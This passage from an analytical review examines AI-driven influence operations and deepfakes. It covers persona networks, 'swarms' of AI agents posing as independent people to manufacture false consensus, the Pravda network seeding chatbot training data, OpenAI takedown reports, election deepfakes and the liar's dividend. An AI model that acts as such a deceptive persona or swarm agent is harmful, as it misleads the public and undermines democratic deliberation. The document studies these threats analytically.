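The newer worry is that AI will run the accounts as well as write for them. The standard example is now a set of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*. The documents concern using AI to profile individuals and to run personas, invented people with a consistent character, that try to influence those individuals. In the worked example, good profiling would raise the share of readers who are open to the message. If that share and the persuasion rate both tripled, 180 people would change their view instead of 20, with no extra posts or readers.

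The documents are better evidence of what a firm wanted to build or sell than of what it achieved. Rid warned Hendrix that contractors exaggerate their effects because they want funding and contracts, and he made the same complaint about firms in Washington that fight disinformation. Experiments on tailored messages have also found only small gains. The prediction by Goldstein and colleagues that more firms would enter the business has better support. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection company Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services.

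Schneier on Security's *Political Disinformation and AI* describes a persona that might post about an invented daily life, join interest groups, and only occasionally say something political. One such account would have negligible influence, but thousands or millions might have a lot more.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) develop this into a theory of "swarms" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could map a social network, find receptive communities and join them. It could also test huge numbers of variations on a message and spread the ones that drew the most engagement.

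The greatest danger they describe is a false consensus. People take cues from what others seem to think, and they give more weight to opinions that appear independent. The many accounts in a swarm could pose as independent people in one community and like one another's posts so that ranking algorithms show those posts to more people. What each reader sees might then become more persuasive even if total attention stayed fixed.

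Wilde takes the null result from the study of Russian Twitter accounts in 2016 as a sign that people are hard to influence. Schroeder and colleagues instead treat the operation's narrow reach as an example of the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to adjust, and they expect AI to remove those limits. But audience demand explains better than a shortage of labour why the posts went mainly to strong Republicans. A swarm would overcome that limit only if it could win acceptance among people who did not already want its message. That is possible, but Schroeder and colleagues do not show it happening, and they call their account of the harms conditional. They also allow that a flood of AI posts might drive readers back to well-known people and verified news outlets, which would make swarms less effective.

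*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched" as recently as October 2026. It called for observable signs that researchers could use to recognise a swarm, such as persistence, adaptation and the division of tasks among accounts.

Some operations may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If the material affects a chatbot's answers, it reaches people who would never have visited the sites. The network's design is decent evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how often chatbots repeat the material.

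### What operations have achieved

The best field evidence on reach comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence. In one case, a Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most popular tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably made the difference. This is only one batch, but it suggests that reach is limited by the size of the audience a propagandist already has, not by how much content they can produce.

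A much larger Chinese effort also drew little engagement. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and self-hosted Chinese AI models. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found from the operation against Takaichi had more than four views.

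OpenAI rates most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond its original accounts and platform. The table covers three operations from the February 2026 report and one each from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

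| Operation and AI output | Audience on social media | Wider spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone": articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Typically under ten reactions per Facebook post | Some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| "No Bell": pro-Russian articles and posts about Africa | About 3,000 followers for one page, almost none for three others | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
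| "Fish Food": posts and comments for Rybar and other accounts | Tens of thousands of followers for many accounts | Several platforms, no mainstream coverage found | High 3 |
| "Tech and Tariffs": Chinese comments and cartoons about US policy | Little or no engagement for most posts | None found | 1 |
| Burke Institute: posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers for typical Telegram channels | Some signs of reaching real audiences | Low 3 |

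The two highest ratings went to operations that did badly on social media but got articles into the news. None of the reports measures whether anyone changed their mind, so an operation's rating doesn't show whether it persuaded people.

Another Chinese campaign in the June report blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and used AI to help with distribution as well as writing. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had it polish a plan for Facebook that combined realistic personas, advertisements and repeated testing. OpenAI still found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

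These reports support Narayanan and Kapoor, but OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and get caught, and these may be the less careful ones. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product wasn't decisive.

Reach is also the wrong measure for some operations, because frightening one person into silence doesn't require a large audience. The Chinese teams harassed dissidents, filed false reports against their accounts and impersonated them. According to the user's own updates, some dissidents posted less or gave up.

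The February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used social media advertisements to reach Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where people and software continued the conversation. The scammers' records suggest they had hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. Political campaigns have less to offer than romance, but they could also buy advertisements to find people willing to talk to a chatbot.

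Outside the company reports, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. They reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change, and that readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is evidence that AI can raise output without lowering quality, but it doesn't establish that more people read the site.

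### Measuring the difference AI makes

A before-and-after comparison of that kind needs a baseline, and most operations don't have one. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie paper, sets out what researchers would need to know. Wilde was one of eleven contributors but not one of the four authors. Ben Nimmo investigates influence operations at OpenAI.

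A review covered 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. More than a third raised the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, and over a fifth that it would make influence operations easier to scale. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off surveys or experiments on narrow topics. The large studies of chatbot persuasion came later and are also experiments.

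Lai and colleagues call the relationship between the amount of content produced and the audience reached "complex and nonlinear", a more cautious position than Narayanan and Kapoor's. To find out what AI adds, researchers would need to know how much content operations produced before they had AI, but most existing work is separate case studies that nobody has compiled systematically. They would also need a reliable way to identify AI content and a way to separate its effects from those of the platforms, news outlets and influencers that carry it.

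They recommend starting with narrower questions than whether AI harms democracy, such as how false information about polling places affects voting. Researchers could survey people who had planned to vote, ask what information they consulted, and count those who missed their chance because AI-generated content misled them.

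## Deepfakes, elections and the institutions that check evidence

Anyone can write that a politician took a bribe, but many people would treat a video of it as proof, so a fake recording is a different threat from a fake article. In the abstract of *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde grants that machine learning has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. He would rather rely on courts, newsrooms and other institutions than on digital remedies such as detection software or watermarks.

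On the Lawfare podcast by Sherman and colleagues, Wilde discussed the lessons of earlier changes in audiovisual technology, the centuries of fakery that came with them, and how law and policy might depend less on technology. The word "backstop" in his title is also the central term in a dispute between philosophers about why people believe recordings.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

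Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know from others. Trusting others is reasonable partly because those who lie or talk carelessly get a bad reputation. Recordings strengthen the incentive to be honest and careful. Sometimes they correct the record directly, as in 1974, when a tape from Richard Nixon's office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the Watergate inquiry. Rini thinks it matters more that people routinely speak more carefully about public events because somebody may have recorded those events.

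Deepfakes could destroy this check even if they fooled no one. Rini imagines a series of "backstop crises", in which a damaging recording appears, the person in it calls it fake, and experts argue for weeks while the public divides along party lines. People gradually learn that anyone can dispute any recording. A recording then has no more authority than a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it, so it can't settle a conflict between witnesses.

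The obvious objection is that people have long faked photographs. Stalin's retouchers removed comrades who had fallen from favor from official pictures, and in 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for two girls' photographs of fairies. Rini replies that video has served as the check on photographs, and that until recently nobody could fake a second video overnight to support the first. In 2016 a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager had grabbed her arm, and the campaign answered that none of the cameras present had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, both of which a campaign in the same position today could call fake.

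### Old fakes and professional norms

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that recordings never had authority of their own. People can rely on a thermometer because others designed and maintained it properly, and on a news photograph because news photographers who manipulate pictures get punished. Deepfakes break norms that people already break in other ways, such as by slowing footage down or showing it out of context. On this view, deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable but don't turn it into a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may be able to check witnesses against one another, so no single source has to be the foundation for the rest.

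His history shows that the alarm is old. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert sold invented scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he made by putting communards' heads on actors' bodies. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. Manipulation was widespread in American newspapers from the 1880s to the 1920s, and it declined because news photographers publicly committed themselves to accuracy and made "faker" an insult.

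This supports Wilde's remedy, because a profession did build trust in a medium that was easy to fake. But it took decades, and newspapers controlled which photographs most people saw, whereas anyone can now publish a video. Habgood-Coote also relied partly on the poor quality of deepfakes in 2022, such as one of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, but that point is out of date. According to *Deepfake Defences*, by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, newer tools produce much more lifelike results and require only modest technical skill. Farid (2025), in *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, takes a position between the two philosophers, arguing that manipulation is not fundamentally new but that the ease of making and spreading it has raised the risks.

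Habgood-Coote unfairly lists Rini among the writers who look to technology for a solution. On the page Habgood-Coote cites, Rini argues that detectors would start an arms race with forgers, and that even with a reliable detector, corrections would lag behind fakes that had already spread further. In his abstract, Wilde agrees with Rini that the technology has changed, but he is closer to Habgood-Coote on the remedy. Rini's best example, the Nixon tape, also helps Wilde's case. The tape was devastating partly because it came from the president's own recording system and he surrendered it after a legal fight, which made it much harder to deny than an anonymous copy would have been.

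### What courts can do

Courts are probably the best example of an institution that can protect against deepfakes, since testing doubtful evidence is their job. In *Deepest Fakes* (2026), Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky argue that the law of evidence can adapt even to fakes that nobody can detect, as it once adapted to photographs.

Legal scholars disagree about how much needs to change. An American judge normally lets a jury consider a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026) describes several proposals for recordings that one side calls fake. Rebecca Delfino would have the judge first decide whether the recording is more likely than not to be authentic, much as judges already screen expert testimony. John LaMonaca would require corroboration. Riana Pfefferkorn and some courts are more confident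 that the existing system can cope.

None of these proposals relies on software to decide whether evidence is authentic. But they are hard to apply to elections, because a court can question witnesses under oath and deliberate for months, while voters may have only a weekend to judge a recording.

### The 2024 elections

During the 2024 campaigns, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Trump circulated an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Swift corrected it publicly. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

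Simon and Altay came to a similar conclusion in their July 2025 review, arguing that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, overshadowed AI. Much of their case comes from research on ordinary campaigning. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. In another study, researchers targeted 1.7 million persuadable voters with an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. If well-funded professional campaigns have so little effect, a few fake videos probably won't have much more.

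Simon and Altay also argue that realism matters less in politics than in a criminal trial, because someone who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a false caption. This fits the finding in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that the AI-generated claims that got the most traction in 2024 supported existing narratives, such as Trump and Vance's false claim that Haitians were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Simon and Altay add that news organisations have a strong reason not to publish fakes, because competitors would expose them and their audience would leave. This argument about reputation is close to Wilde's about institutions.

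These are good reasons to expect small effects on average, but they don't show that deepfakes had no effect in 2024. The average effect of ordinary advertisements is a poor guide to the effect of a convincing fake that appears the night before a close vote. If such a fake swayed a few thousand people, the effect would be very hard to see in the results. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries and accept that AI content might have more influence where voters have little other information.

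A competing explanation for the calm is that precautions worked. Experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had limited harmful uses of AI, and one said that attention from advocates, officials, researchers and the public "did matter". If so, some of the alarm was useful. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) adds that fakes were easier to spot in 2024 and that campaign staff feared a backlash if they used them.

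### The 2026 midterms

Linzer and Harper warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) that the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". The fear of a backlash didn't last. In June 2026, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that campaign advertisements with AI-generated clips were "everywhere", and that some campaigns voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. No general rule required disclosure, although 26 states had passed laws on political deepfakes by December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

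In Texas, the Republican group Citizens for Sanity spent a six-figure sum on advertisements featuring a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes the fake Talarico wearing a dress and singing a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things". Reuters reviewed publicly available advertisements and found that Republicans used deepfake technology more often than Democrats, in a report The Express Tribune (2026) carried in March. Republicans were following the example of the White House, which had released scores of AI-generated videos.

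Strategists and other experts told Reuters that the advertisements appeared to work, though strategists have an interest in thinking so. The article's other evidence is a study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and the videos affected their opinions. Neither the experts' opinions nor the study shows whether the advertisements changed any votes. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them.

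The Texas advertisements are also domestic and came from a known group, so they don't test Wilde's claims about covert foreign propaganda. They are more of a problem for Habgood-Coote's argument about institutions, which depends on people punishing those who break the norms. In American campaign advertising, the fear of punishment seems to have faded within two years.

Fact-checking also does little against a video like the Talarico song, which hardly anyone would mistake for a real performance. Institutions can establish that such a video is fake, but it can do damage even if nobody believes it. Rini quotes an early example from 2018, when a Reddit user asked for a fake gay video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and explained, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

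### Dismissing genuine evidence

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage, which is Rini's worry in practical form, grows as people hear more about deepfakes.

During the 2024 campaign, people spread a viral claim that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a crowd at an airport, because the side of her plane showed no reflection of it. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd, thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. The institutions that check evidence worked well in this case, at least for people willing to listen to them.

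It worked much less well in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018, and nobody saw him in public for months. When he appeared in a video late that year, some opponents claimed that the army had used a deepfake to hide his death. The video was probably genuine, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. Bongo's video had very few independent witnesses, compared with thousands for Harris's crowd. A secret recording of a private conversation also has few witnesses, so a politician caught on one has a better chance of denying it successfully.

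Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of real political scandals and then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. False claims that the story was misinformation increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but were largely ineffective against video. The video result helps Wilde's argument because it suggests that people still treated video as hard to deny. But the experiments predate the best current video generators, so the result may no longer hold.

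Simon and Altay report that people tend to be too sceptical of true news rather than too trusting of false news. They use this to explain why persuasion is difficult. This scepticism makes deepfakes less dangerous as propaganda, but it also makes people more receptive to a liar who dismisses real evidence as fake.

### Whether the institutions are strong enough

Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, agrees with Wilde that technology can't solve the problem alone. A certificate of authenticity is useless to someone who distrusts its issuer. But he thinks the institutions are weakening. Universities, libraries, journalism and science are under financial and political strain, and social media companies have dismantled the teams that dealt with harmful content. He also believes that much of the online audience no longer cares whether something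 is authentic.

If that last claim is right, it weakens Wilde's argument more than the others, because better checking would do little for people who don't want to know the answer. Wihbey asserts it in a short essay without measuring it. Simon and Altay cite international surveys in which people still often turn to mainstream media despite low trust in them. That only partly answers Wihbey, since someone can read a newspaper every day and still reject its verdict on a video that embarrasses their party.

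The US government has also reduced its capacity to identify foreign fakes. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere.

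Newsrooms can't easily replace these offices, because investigators with access to intelligence can sometimes tell who made a fake. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Trump. Local election officials said it was fake, and a day later federal agencies publicly attributed it to Russia. The video was staged, so software that looks for signs of AI would not have exposed it.

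Wilde's abstract refers to "improved" institutions, so he may not think the present ones are adequate. But his remedy works only if someone pays for the improvements and the public accepts the results. Wihbey wants social media companies to subsidise journalism at arm's length, support local news and give priority to verified sources. Companies that have been cutting this sort of work are unlikely to do these things without pressure.

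### Harms that don't need a large audience

Most early deepfakes had nothing to do with politics. The security company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 online in the summer of 2019, and 96% were pornographic. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, warns that people are now producing child sexual abuse material with AI at an alarming pace. This often includes fake nudes that young people make of one another, disproportionately of girls. Fraud doesn't need a large audience either, since a criminal who clones a finance director's voice only has to fool one employee for a few minutes.

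These harms don't count against Wilde's view of influence operations, but they limit what follows from it, because deepfakes could do a great deal of damage without changing any election result. Institutions can prevent some of that damage. For example, a company that makes staff confirm large payments by calling a known number is protected even against a perfect imitation of the director's voice. But proving that a sexual image is fake does much less for the girl in it, because her classmates may have known it was fake when they shared it.
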